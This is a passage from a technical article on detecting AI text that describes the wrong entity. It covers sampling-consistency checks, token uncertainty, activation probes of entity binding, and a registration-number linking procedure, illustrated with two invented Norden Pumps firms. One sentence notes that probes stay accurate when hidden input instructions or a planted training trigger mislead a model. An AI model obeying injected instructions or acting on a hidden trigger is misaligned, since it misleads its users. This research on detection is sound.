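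SelfCheckGPT has the same weakness, and it can rate correct text as more suspicious than wrong text. Suppose 18 of the 20 extra answers describe the Leeds firm and two describe the Aarhus firm. A sentence true only of Leeds then scores about 0.1, while a sentence true only of Aarhus, the firm the user wanted, scores about 0.9. One module of a newer method, *SelfCheck-Eval*, relies on the assumption that hallucinated content has unusual word patterns compared with typical responses. That assumption fails whenever the typical response is about the wrong firm.

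Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different parts of a life without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 GPT-4 biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The wording of these questions affects whether the check catches frame-level errors. "When did Norden Pumps open?" could produce answers about both firms, while "When did Norden Pumps of Leeds open?" would produce answers that agree and hide the mistake.

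### Errors that do not vary

Semantic entropy is good at predicting ordinary mistakes. Its AUC averaged 79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 69 for a version that treated every difference in wording as a disagreement. Guessing would score 50, as in the MontageLie test.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They write that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and they list "consistent errors learned from the training data" among the mistakes it is not suited to.

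The clinical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* draws a broader conclusion from the method. It describes an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree and recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate. This is reasonable on average, but ten leaflets on multiple sclerosis for the patient with mitral stenosis would all pass because they agree with each other.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such cases directly, using trivia and science questions. It called an error "self-consistent" if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table shows the range of AUC across four models and two question sets.

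| Check | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92 | 36–54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 65–86 | 46–63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85 | 53–75 |

Semantic entropy collapses partly because Tan and colleagues chose the repeated errors in the test for their lack of variation. The drop in the other two rows is more informative, since neither of those checks compares samples. Larger models made fewer varied errors, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. A growing share of the remaining errors may therefore be the kind that these checks miss.

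Agreement and accuracy also need separate measurements. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions while changing features that should not matter, such as the order of the options. It uses the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases where overall accuracy stays stable while individual answers change. On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, and their accuracy varied by less than half a point between versions. But Llama2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama3. Llama3's errors were more often stable, so repeating the question would reveal fewer of them.

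Ganesh and colleagues then used three benchmarks to test what four simple hallucination detectors were responding to. The detectors' scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only six. They conclude that such techniques detect consistency and not correctness. That is slightly too strong, since scores did differ with correctness in those six, but it fits the results well on TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, where none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. The models in these tests are old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a report.

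In their results on retrieval-augmented generation, rewording a question often made the search return different documents, most often for questions with unstable answers. This suggests that someone who repeats a request to look for a mix-up can improve the check by rewording the request and running the search again each time. If all ten answers use the same documents about the Leeds firm, they will probably agree on Leeds.

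### Preferred readings of a name

A model can settle on the wrong subject because one meaning of a name is much more common than the others. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, studied this with 49 names that can mean a company or something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. They tested six models in four steps:

1. They confirmed that each model could describe both meanings.
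2. They asked the model to group a list of names by what they had in common, which showed the reading it adopted by default.
3. They asked for a property that fits one meaning, such as Apple's founding year, and checked only whether the answer was about the right thing.
4. They turned the model's own answers into questions and asked it to confirm them.

In the third step, the models chose the right reading in 80% of cases when the request contained only the name and the property. Accuracy was 85.4% when the request required the model's preferred reading and 74.5% when it required the other one. Naming the type, as in "company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. Some errors remained even then, as when Mixtral was asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing" and replied that Boeing was a corporation.

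The models' preferred readings followed popularity, measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. For four of the six types of name, all the models preferred the same reading. They read the names of animals and fruits as animals and fruits, but the names of people and places as companies.

A common check is to ask a second model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer about trivia or science, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. But when the subject shares its name with something more famous, both models may describe the famous one, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than the 9.6% suggests.

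The fourth step tested whether each of the six models would confirm its own answers, and none confirmed all of them. Llama-3 confirmed over 80%, while Mistral left more than 30% unconfirmed under its preferred readings and more than 60% under the others. Many of the denials made no sense. For example, GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that as his date of birth. Such a denial is not evidence that the original answer was about the wrong person.

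These models date from 2022 to 2024, and the best did much better than the average. Without a hint, GPT-4o chose the right reading in 88.8% of cases, compared with 70.5% for Mistral. The 80% figure is not an estimate for current systems.

### Confidence in single words

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A token-level check measures how probable the chosen token was, or how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives. It needs only one answer, so it takes the least computation of these methods, but it requires access to the probabilities.

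Manakul and colleagues explain why a model's word probabilities might help with shared names. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many occupations are plausible and their probabilities are nearly even. Low confidence in the word at that point is a useful sign that the name doesn't identify who the text is about.

The signal may be brief, though. Once the text has called John Smith an explorer, words about ships and voyages become likely, whichever John Smith the user meant. Averaging token probabilities over the sentence can hide the one uncertain word. In the GPT-3 passages, the probability of a sentence's least likely token predicted whether the sentence contained an error better than the average did.

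Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested how well such scores locate errors. Their dataset, HalluEntity, divides 157 biographies by ChatGPT into 18,785 labelled "entities". The term is broad here and includes words like "is" as well as names and dates. About 15% of the entities were wrong. The researchers took the probabilities from 17 other models, because ChatGPT's own were not part of the test. These are the results with Llama3-8B:

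| Score | What it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Probability of the chosen token | 57 |
| Entropy | Spread over possible tokens | 57 |
| CCP | Probability, adjusted for alternatives with the same meaning | 57 |
| SAR | Probability, weighted by the token's importance to the sentence | 67 |
| Focus | Probability and spread for key words, plus doubts carried over from earlier words | 78 |

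The first three methods are barely better than guessing. Focus is the most relevant to frame-level errors because it carries uncertainty about earlier words forward to later ones, and in a text about the wrong person every claim depends on an early choice. At its best setting, it found 66% of the wrong entities, but only 38% of the entities it flagged were wrong. It often flagged correct names, and carrying uncertainty forward also led it to penalise correct words. Larger models rarely gave better scores.

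Word position also caused problems for the simple likelihood score. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six, but the score raised more false alarms at the start and missed more errors at the end.

HalluEntity mainly tests whether a score can detect wrong details. Its labels come from FActScore's atomic facts, and in one of the two examples that guided the labelling, the subject's name is labelled true although half of the facts about her are false. Yeh and colleagues also merged FActScore's "irrelevant" facts with its unsupported ones, so a true fact about a namesake and an invented one get the same label. A score could do well on this dataset without detecting that a whole biography describes someone else.

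Newer methods do better on the dataset but still make errors. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUC of 77.6 for a prompt to GPT-5.2 and 79.7 for the best system, which extracts facts from the text and verifies them. Neither method relies on token confidence alone. If confidence scores from the finished text are this weak, the model's internal activations may provide a better signal.

### Detecting an ambiguous request

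These methods are more useful before the model writes the full text. If a user asks for a report on "Norden Pumps" and the model's short test answers place the firm sometimes in Aarhus and sometimes in Leeds, the system can ask which firm the user means. This takes little computation and doesn't require a company register.

Answers can still hide the ambiguity. Suppose a model has information only about the Leeds firm and gives 1952 as the opening year for either firm. The request has two readings, but all the answers agree. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) call this suppression in *From Answers to Interpretations*. The opposite, inflation, occurs when small changes in wording produce different answers to a question that has only one meaning.

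Their alternative applies the entropy formula to possible readings of the request instead of to the answers. A model lists possible clarifications of the request, groups those that mean the same and, in one version, estimates how likely each reading is. If the request is equally likely to refer to either of two firms, the entropy is $\ln 2$, even if the model would give the same year for both.

Nahum and colleagues tested this on ambiguous questions about facts, images and databases, using three models. Its average AUC was 63.3, against 60.9 for the best method that compares answers. On the factual questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing answers did slightly better, at 72.0 to 71.5, but used about four times as many output tokens. The reduction in tokens is clearer than the gain in accuracy, and neither method is reliable enough to decide alone when to interrupt a user.

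*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that a separate signal for ambiguity also helps to predict errors, because ordinary uncertainty scores mix ambiguity with missing knowledge. A system can resolve ambiguity by asking the user a question, but it needs to search for missing knowledge.

Ambiguity in the request is different from an error in the text. If the user writes "Norden Pumps of Aarhus", a good ambiguity detector will find only one reading, but the system can still retrieve the Leeds firm's documents and write about the wrong company.

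### When every run is different

Repeated answers are harder to interpret when the request is open-ended. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, ran Google's deep research system ten times on the same cybersecurity prompt. The median report had 5,292 words, mentioned 162 distinct entities and cited 79 web addresses. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of entities in both by the number in either:

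$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

The median for entities was 0.12, so two reports with 162 entities each would share about 35. For citations, the median was just over 0.01, so two typical reports shared only one or two web addresses. Even after ten runs, new reports still mentioned entities that none of the earlier ones had.

Most of this disagreement probably isn't error, because two good reports on a large subject can leave out different things. The overlap was highest for countries and known attacker groups, where the list of candidates is short, and close to zero for security products and techniques. Pykälä and Kaski did not check the reports' accuracy, studied only one system and one prompt, and could not separate changes in the search results from changes in the writing. Still, a check that flagged any two runs that differed this much would flag nearly every pair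 of reports in their study.

A comparison of runs would be more informative if it covered only facts with one correct value for each subject. The ten reports on Norden Pumps could differ in almost everything they mention, but each should give the same registration number. If three gave the Leeds firm's number and seven gave the Aarhus firm's, a reader would know that the system was confusing two companies. But if all ten gave the Leeds number, the comparison would show no disagreement, even if the reports were meant to describe the Aarhus firm.

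## Probes of how a model ties facts to entities

If a report on Norden Pumps includes facts about another firm, the model may have confused the two firms while processing its input, or kept them separate and then output the wrong fact. Comparing finished answers can't show which error occurred, so researchers look for the difference in the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute for each token of text.

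A *probe*, as *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses the term, is a classifier trained to sort a model's inputs or outputs using only its activations. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain the information it was trained to detect, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls this "intervention faithfulness" and measures it by the distance between the actual output after the change and the expected output. In a looser sense, "probe" also covers these interventions.

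### Tags that join a fact to a name

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, a model has to keep each person with the right country. They proposed that it does this with *binding IDs*, internal tags that are the same for a person and a country that belong together. If $a$ is a country and $k$ is the number of the pair it belongs to, the activation is a simple sum:

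$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is the tag. People have a matching formula.

If this is right, swapping the two countries' tags should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags from 500 samples, then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows the percentage of the time LLaMA-30b still answered according to the original text.

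| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries' tags exchanged | 0 | 3 |
| People's tags exchanged | 0 | 1 |
| Both exchanged | 97 | 99 |
| Random changes of the same size | 97–98 | 100 |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the right answers because each person again shares a tag with the right country. Random changes have no effect, so the result depends on these particular directions in the activations.

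Tags from other tasks also worked, though less well. With three pairs, the model scored 88% with the task's own tags, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from a task with short biographies. Guessing would score 33%. The biography task was the only one whose attributes were several tokens long, as most facts in a real report are. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

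When two tags lie close together, the model's accuracy falls towards 50%. Blends could start this way if two people with the same name get similar tags, but the experiment can't confirm this because Alice and Bob have different names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* found that models separate namesakes fairly well internally, which suggests that many blends arise later, when the model retrieves a fact.

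### Reading statements from the activations

Exchanging tags shows that binding exists, but a checker needs to know which facts the model has bound to whom. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool for this. Given a text about Greg, a nurse, and Laura, a physicist, it works in two steps:

1. Probes on each token pick out the names and the occupations.
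2. The tool compares the tokens within a "binding subspace", the part of the activations where "Greg" closely resembles "nurse" but not "physicist". It joins the tokens that match and returns the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

The probes were trained on simple English templates, but they also worked on short stories and on Spanish translations. A model can represent a text correctly and still answer wrongly, since the probes remained accurate even when hidden instructions in the input, a trigger planted during training, or gender bias led the model to give answers that did not reflect the text.

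A probe might show that a model writing a biography had tied the birth year and the death year to different people before attributing both to one person. The probe would first need to recognise the relevant facts. The 2024 version of *Monitoring Latent World States* describes a test with a fixed list of relations and properties, but a company report can contain almost any kind of fact.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured how often a model's activations still contain the right binding when its answer is wrong. Each test listed eight names, each with a one-word task, then added 64 random tokens and asked for one person's task. They trained a probe to read the right task from the activations and tried it on the questions the model had answered wrongly. Across 14 models, the probe was right on about 32% of these questions, compared with 12.5% for a random choice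 among the eight tasks. When they kept the list fixed and changed only the name in the question, the probe's answer tended to change accordingly, so it wasn't just picking up the most recent word.

Disagreement between the probe and the model's answer predicted errors better than the model's confidence did, by 7.9 points of AUC. But its advantage over entropy, a score that needs no probe, was only 2.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Ravulapalli and colleagues also shifted the activations towards the probe's answer, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points across eight models. However, this also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

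### What happens in longer texts

A tag for each pair is enough to explain texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on longer lists and found that they retrieve facts in three ways. In one example, each of two inputs lists what four people love and ends with a question about one of them:

| Place in the list | First input | Second input |
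|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| 2 | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| 3 | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| 4 | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |

They copied the activations at the last token of the second input into the model while it processed the first. The new answer shows what those activations contained:

- "Jam" means that they contained a position. Ann is second in the second list, and jam is second in the first list.
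- "Ale" means that they contained the name Ann, which the first list pairs with ale. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the *lexical* mechanism.
- "Pie" means that they contained a pointer directly to the answer, the *reflexive* mechanism.

Position worked well at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it explained only about 20% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the expected position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula for the score of group $i$:

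$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the position, the name and the pointer indicate, and each $w$ is a weight fitted to data. The first term is a bell curve, so it also gives neighbouring groups some score. Its width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

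Adding 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups weakened the system further. Gemma 2 2B then had almost no usable position information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the lexical mechanism also had less influence. If real documents behave the same way, facts in the middle of a long source are most at risk, and the model is most likely to attach them to a neighbouring entity. For example, it might mix up the details of the Leeds and Aarhus firms if a register lists them one after the other.

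Recall also falls as the number of pairs grows. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs it took for a model's recall to fall halfway from its single-pair level to chance. The median was three pairs for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones, although the two groups overlapped. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, so today's leading systems can probably handle many more pairs. But they are also used for harder tasks, such as the deep research reports that mentioned 162 entities each.

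Repeating which fact belongs to which entity helps a model answer correctly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 answers right when the facts were far from the question about them. When the researchers restated the correct pairing near the question, it got 399 right. This suggests repeating the full identity ("Norden Pumps of Aarhus", with its registration number) in the instructions for every section of a long report.

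It is uncertain whether these results carry over to real long documents. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* mainly uses synthetic tasks with one-token answers and leaves questions about natural documents open. Ravulapalli and colleagues used lists of single words, and the filler text in *Mixing Mechanisms* contained no names. None of these experiments examined a generated report of several pages. Texts in which facts change may be harder still. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tracked objects moved between boxes, and probes on Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of the overall situation at the final token.

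### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Binding explains how a model mixes up facts in its context. When a model relies on what it learned in training, it can also make mistakes because a name seems familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this with basketball players, films, cities and songs. It classed an entity as "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if the model got every fact wrong.

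They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", while its counterpart for known names responded to "Michael Jordan".

These features affect whether the model answers a question. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common. In one case, the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, an invented player it had previously declined to answer about. The features also affected how strongly later parts of the model drew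 on the name when retrieving facts.

When people or things share a name, a model may recognise the name without identifying which one the user means. If it was trained on a lot of text about Norden Pumps of Leeds, the name could activate the "known" feature even when the user means the Aarhus firm. The model would then answer with facts about the Leeds firm when it should have declined. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Ferrando and colleagues did not test shared names.

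### When common knowledge crowds out rare knowledge

A model can also have the right facts and fail to use them. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" had such strong associations that the word "singer" hardly affected the answer, an effect the paper calls *knowledge overshadowing*.

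To measure it, they trained models from scratch on artificial data in which every statement was correct. Pairs of statements shared most of their tokens but differed in a few distinguishing ones, and one version appeared more often than the other. The hallucination rate $R$ is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. They fitted three formulas, each with the other two factors held constant:

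$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

- $P$ is how many times more often the common version appears in the training data.
- $L$ is the length of the rare prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one word out of seven distinguishes the request, so $L = 7$.
- $S$ is the size of the model.

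The remaining letters are fitted constants. All three factors increased the error rate, so a larger model did worse. The formulas also predicted error rates after further training on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%.

The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than the formulas. The "law" must fail at some point, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100%, and the tests only covered ratios up to 100 to 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure popularity precisely in large real-world datasets, so nobody could use the formula to calculate the chance that a model will describe the wrong Norden Pumps.

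Fame also explains less than the theory might suggest. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions where the models hallucinated. Errors were therefore less likely when the wrong scientist was more famous. However, overshadowing may be weaker when a question names both candidates, as these did, than when it gives a single name that could refer to two people.

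Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, and it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they described the box at greater length, still with a dead cat, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment. One example proves little, but a model could miss a two-word phrase like "of Aarhus" in a long request in the same way.

Their remedy compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without a particular word in the request, such as "singer". If removing "singer" makes little difference, the model probably wasn't using it. The method then favours words that become more likely when "singer" is present. On one set of questions about time, this raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 41% to 65%.

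### Errors that look like correct recall

If a model draws on real knowledge about the wrong person, its activations may look the same as when it is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12,293 short factual prompts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* In their main example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama has strong connections to Chicago, so the model retrieves a real association but mistakes it for his birthplace. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about "Brenda Johnston" might guess "Portland".

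To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the next-word probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error *associated*. Otherwise, they called it *unassociated*. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then used AUC to measure how well several signals could distinguish each group from correct answers.

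| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's activations | 65 | 91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 58 | 92 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 69 | 93 |
| Probability of the answer | 49 | 86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 48 | 87 |

The test is partly circular because the researchers selected associated errors for their dependence on the name, and correct answers typically depend on it too. But the selection did not involve changing the activations of the name or the last token, and those changes had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. The probe on the last token did best, but its score of 69 is still too low to rely on.

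Training a model to decline such questions ran into the same problem. LLaMA declined 82% of new unassociated errors after training on that type, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on those. Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular.

An account of the Leeds firm under the Aarhus firm's name would probably be even harder to detect. Obama was not born in Chicago, but everything in the Leeds report is true of a firm called Norden Pumps, so a detector that responds to whether the model is recalling real knowledge should fail to flag it. Cheang and colleagues tested single answers, not long texts, so this prediction still needs a direct test.

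### Probing a model by asking it questions

Most users can't see a model's activations, but they can test how it ties facts to entities by checking what it writes. In an invented example, a model receives an article on each of two women named Ruth Calder, a chemist born in 1921 and a judge born in 1948. It is asked for a biography of the chemist and writes about a single Ruth Calder.

A tester then opens a new conversation containing the two articles and asks, for each claim in the biography, which Ruth Calder it concerns and when she was born. The answers might look like this:

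| Claim in the biography | Birth year of the person it concerns |
|---|---|
| She studied in Glasgow | 1921 |
| She published widely on dyes | 1921 |
| She was the first in her family to attend university | 1948 |
| She led an inquiry into rail safety | 1948 |

The biography mixes facts about different people, and its last two claims should be removed. Asking only for the subject's birth year would probably have returned 1921 and would not have revealed the mix-up. The tester also needs to ask for an identity key and not just a name, since the name would be "Ruth Calder" for every claim.

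Another test is to swap the names and check whether the facts move with them, much as Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags. The two women have the same name, so the tester relabels them "Calder A" (the chemist) and "Calder B" (the judge) and requests a biography of Calder A. The tester then swaps the labels in the articles and asks again. The second biography should describe the judge. If the rail inquiry appears in both, the model is not connecting it to the label. But the labels themselves may prevent the confusion, so a good result doesn't show that the original biography was free of it.

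A simpler probe removes "the chemist" from the request, much like the remedy for overshadowing. If the model writes the same mixture with and without those words, it was probably ignoring them. Each version of the request needs several runs.

The evidence for these tests is mostly indirect. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) shows the underlying error in the behaviour of AI agents, which had to do tasks such as sending an email when several contacts had the same name. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but some wrote to the wrong contact. Rules that checked the entity before the agent acted prevented such errors in that test. Asking a model about its own text is less dependable, because the models tested by Sedova and colleagues often failed to confirm their own correct answers. A tester should therefore compare the model's attributions with the articles before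 deleting anything.

### A single wrong subject looks normal

Binding probes can expose a blend only if the model still connects the facts to different people. If it merged the two Ruth Calders while reading, a probe may return the same birth year for every claim. Probes would show nothing unusual in a substitution, because its facts do belong together. In the Leeds report, even a perfect probe would find all ten facts correctly bound to one firm.

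To catch that error, the tester has to supply the intended referent. If the user's request includes the Aarhus firm's registration number, the tester can give the model only the report and its sources, ask for the registration number of the firm described, and compare the answer with the number in the request. The model shouldn't see the request during this test, because it could copy the Aarhus number from it. If the request contains no identity key, the tester can't determine from the activations which firm the user wanted, so the key has to come from the user or an outside record.

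## Checks across documents

A tester who knows the Aarhus firm's registration number can use it to check each chapter and cited document, as well as the finished report. In a long report, most chapters and cited documents are about a particular company. Identifying that company can be quicker than checking sentences, because a single set of accounts from the wrong firm can spoil a whole chapter.

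### Identify first, verify afterwards

The check has five steps:

1. Read the request and write down which company, person, document or jurisdiction the user means. If the request fits two companies, ask the user. Don't take the answer from the report, because its heading may be right when its contents are wrong.
2. List the identity keys. A company's keys include its registration number, registered address and website. They should come from the user or an official register.
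3. Link every section of the report and every cited document to an entity, and note which key decided the matter. Accept "no match" and "can't tell" as answers.
4. Flag every section and document that links to something else or that you can't link.
5. Only then verify the claims, and leave out the flagged documents unless there is a good reason to cite them.

This check starts from the request, whereas D-FActScore links a text to whichever entity fits it best. The steps also work for wrong-domain text if the keys include the field, jurisdiction or version. For the tenant in Scotland, the checker would link each cited statute to the country where it applies.

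Suppose that a user asks for a 30-page report on Norden Pumps of Aarhus and gives its registration number, DK-4471. The Leeds firm's number is UK-2093. (Both numbers are as invented as the firms.) The agent writes five chapters:

| Chapter | Pages | Claims | What the cited documents are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. History | 1–5 | 30 | Aarhus firm (6) |
| 2. Products | 6–12 | 50 | Aarhus firm (8), can't tell (1) |
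| 3. Management | 13–17 | 30 | Aarhus firm (5) |
| 4. Finances | 18–24 | 40 | Leeds firm (4) |
| 5. Outlook | 25–30 | 50 | Aarhus firm (3), the pump market (5) |

A checker that compares each of the report's 200 claims with the document it cites finds support for all of them. A search for contradictions finds none, because all the financial figures come from the same four filings. The currency doesn't reveal the problem either, because chapter 4 converts every amount into euros. But all four filings carry the number UK-2093, and the checker flags them along with the chapter. Chapter 4 is a substitution when read alone, but the report as a whole is a blend.

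The other flags need some judgment. The document the checker can't link is a magazine article that mentions "Norden Pumps" without a city or a number, so someone has to find out which firm the journalist meant. The five market studies in chapter 5 are about neither firm, which is fine because the chapter cites them for facts about the market.

Six claims in chapter 5 are forecasts that the agent calculated from the revenue in chapter 4. Chapter 5's sources don't show this problem, so a checker has to follow the figures from a flagged chapter into the rest of the report. In this example, 46 of the 200 claims need replacing.

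Linking works best while the agent is still researching. Zhan and colleagues found that deep research agents used what they retrieved early much more than what they retrieved late, even when the later material was more relevant. If an agent retrieves the Leeds filings first, the right ones may have little influence when it finds them later.

Some citations can't be linked because the page never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. In another test, giving three models a tool that checks addresses reduced the share of dead links in their answers to below 1%. Checking addresses is worth doing,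 but it wouldn't help with chapter 4, because all four Leeds filings exist.

### Passages from the wrong contract

In the example, the error began when a search returned another firm's filings. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025), Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues measured a similar error in collections of contracts and privacy policies. A retrieval system usually cuts each document into short passages, which were about 500 characters long in their study. A passage requiring "the receiving party" to return all documents could come from almost any non-disclosure agreement, because the parties' names appear elsewhere in the contract.

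*Document-level retrieval mismatch* is the share of retrieved passages that don't come from the document containing the answer. If a system returns ten passages and two come from the right contract, the mismatch is 80%.

For non-disclosure agreements, the mismatch was over 95% in a pool of 362 documents. Choosing passages at random from 362 documents of equal length would give 99.7%, so the system was poor at telling one agreement from another. The figure overstates how often a user would get a wrong answer, because a system that returns the right passage along with 19 from other contracts also has a mismatch of 95%.

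To reduce this mismatch, Reuter and colleagues use a language model to write a summary of each document, about 150 characters long, and add it to the start of every passage from that document before building the search index. They report that this "greatly reduces" the mismatch. The system chose fewer wrong documents on all four collections they tested, however many passages it returned. Mismatch remained especially high for non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies.

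They then worked with two legal experts on a more elaborate prompt, which asked for the details that distinguish a document from others of its type, such as the names of the parties. Summaries from the plain prompt gave better retrieval, possibly because that prompt already asked for the most important entities, so both kinds of summary may have named the parties.

Reuter and colleagues tested only the search, so nobody knows how many of the wrong passages a model would have used in its answer. A model that receives both the summary and the passage might detect that the passage comes from the wrong contract. A contract number in front of each passage might work better than a summary for a checker, because a checker can compare numbers exactly.

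### How often does linking go wrong?

The procedure depends on the linking step, which can make mistakes of its own. The best measurement comes from GPTKB 2.0, the database of facts drawn from a language model. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, explain how it decides whether a name belongs to an existing entry. The system asks GPT-5.1 for facts about one thing, then for facts about everything that those facts mention. Each time a name comes up, it goes through these steps:

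1. It finds the five existing entries with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini reads the name, the fact that mentioned it and a description of each candidate. It then picks a candidate, "none of the above" or "unsure".
2. If the answer is "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new thing.
3. GPT-5-mini compares this description with up to five entries that have exactly the same name. If none of them matches, the system creates a new entry.

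For example, the database already has an entry for the city of Munich when a new statement lists "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. A city can't be an actor's work, so the system creates a separate entry for the film.

The last step is there because some names are too common for one round. The finished database has 309 entries called "Faculty of Law", so five candidates are unlikely to include the right one unless the search specifies the university. Hu and colleagues also built a version without the last step, and it merged 5 of 100 things that should have had their own entries.

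For the full system, people checked 100 decisions of each kind:

| Decision | Wrong out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Merged two mentions with the same name | 2 |
| Kept two things with the same name apart | 0 |
| Merged two mentions with different names | 9 |
| Kept things with different names apart | 5 |

The 2% matters most here, because a wrong merge of this kind lets the system accept a document about a different person with the same name. In one of the two cases, the system had information that Eleonora Gonzaga influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. This was his mother, who died in 1550, but the system chose a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later.

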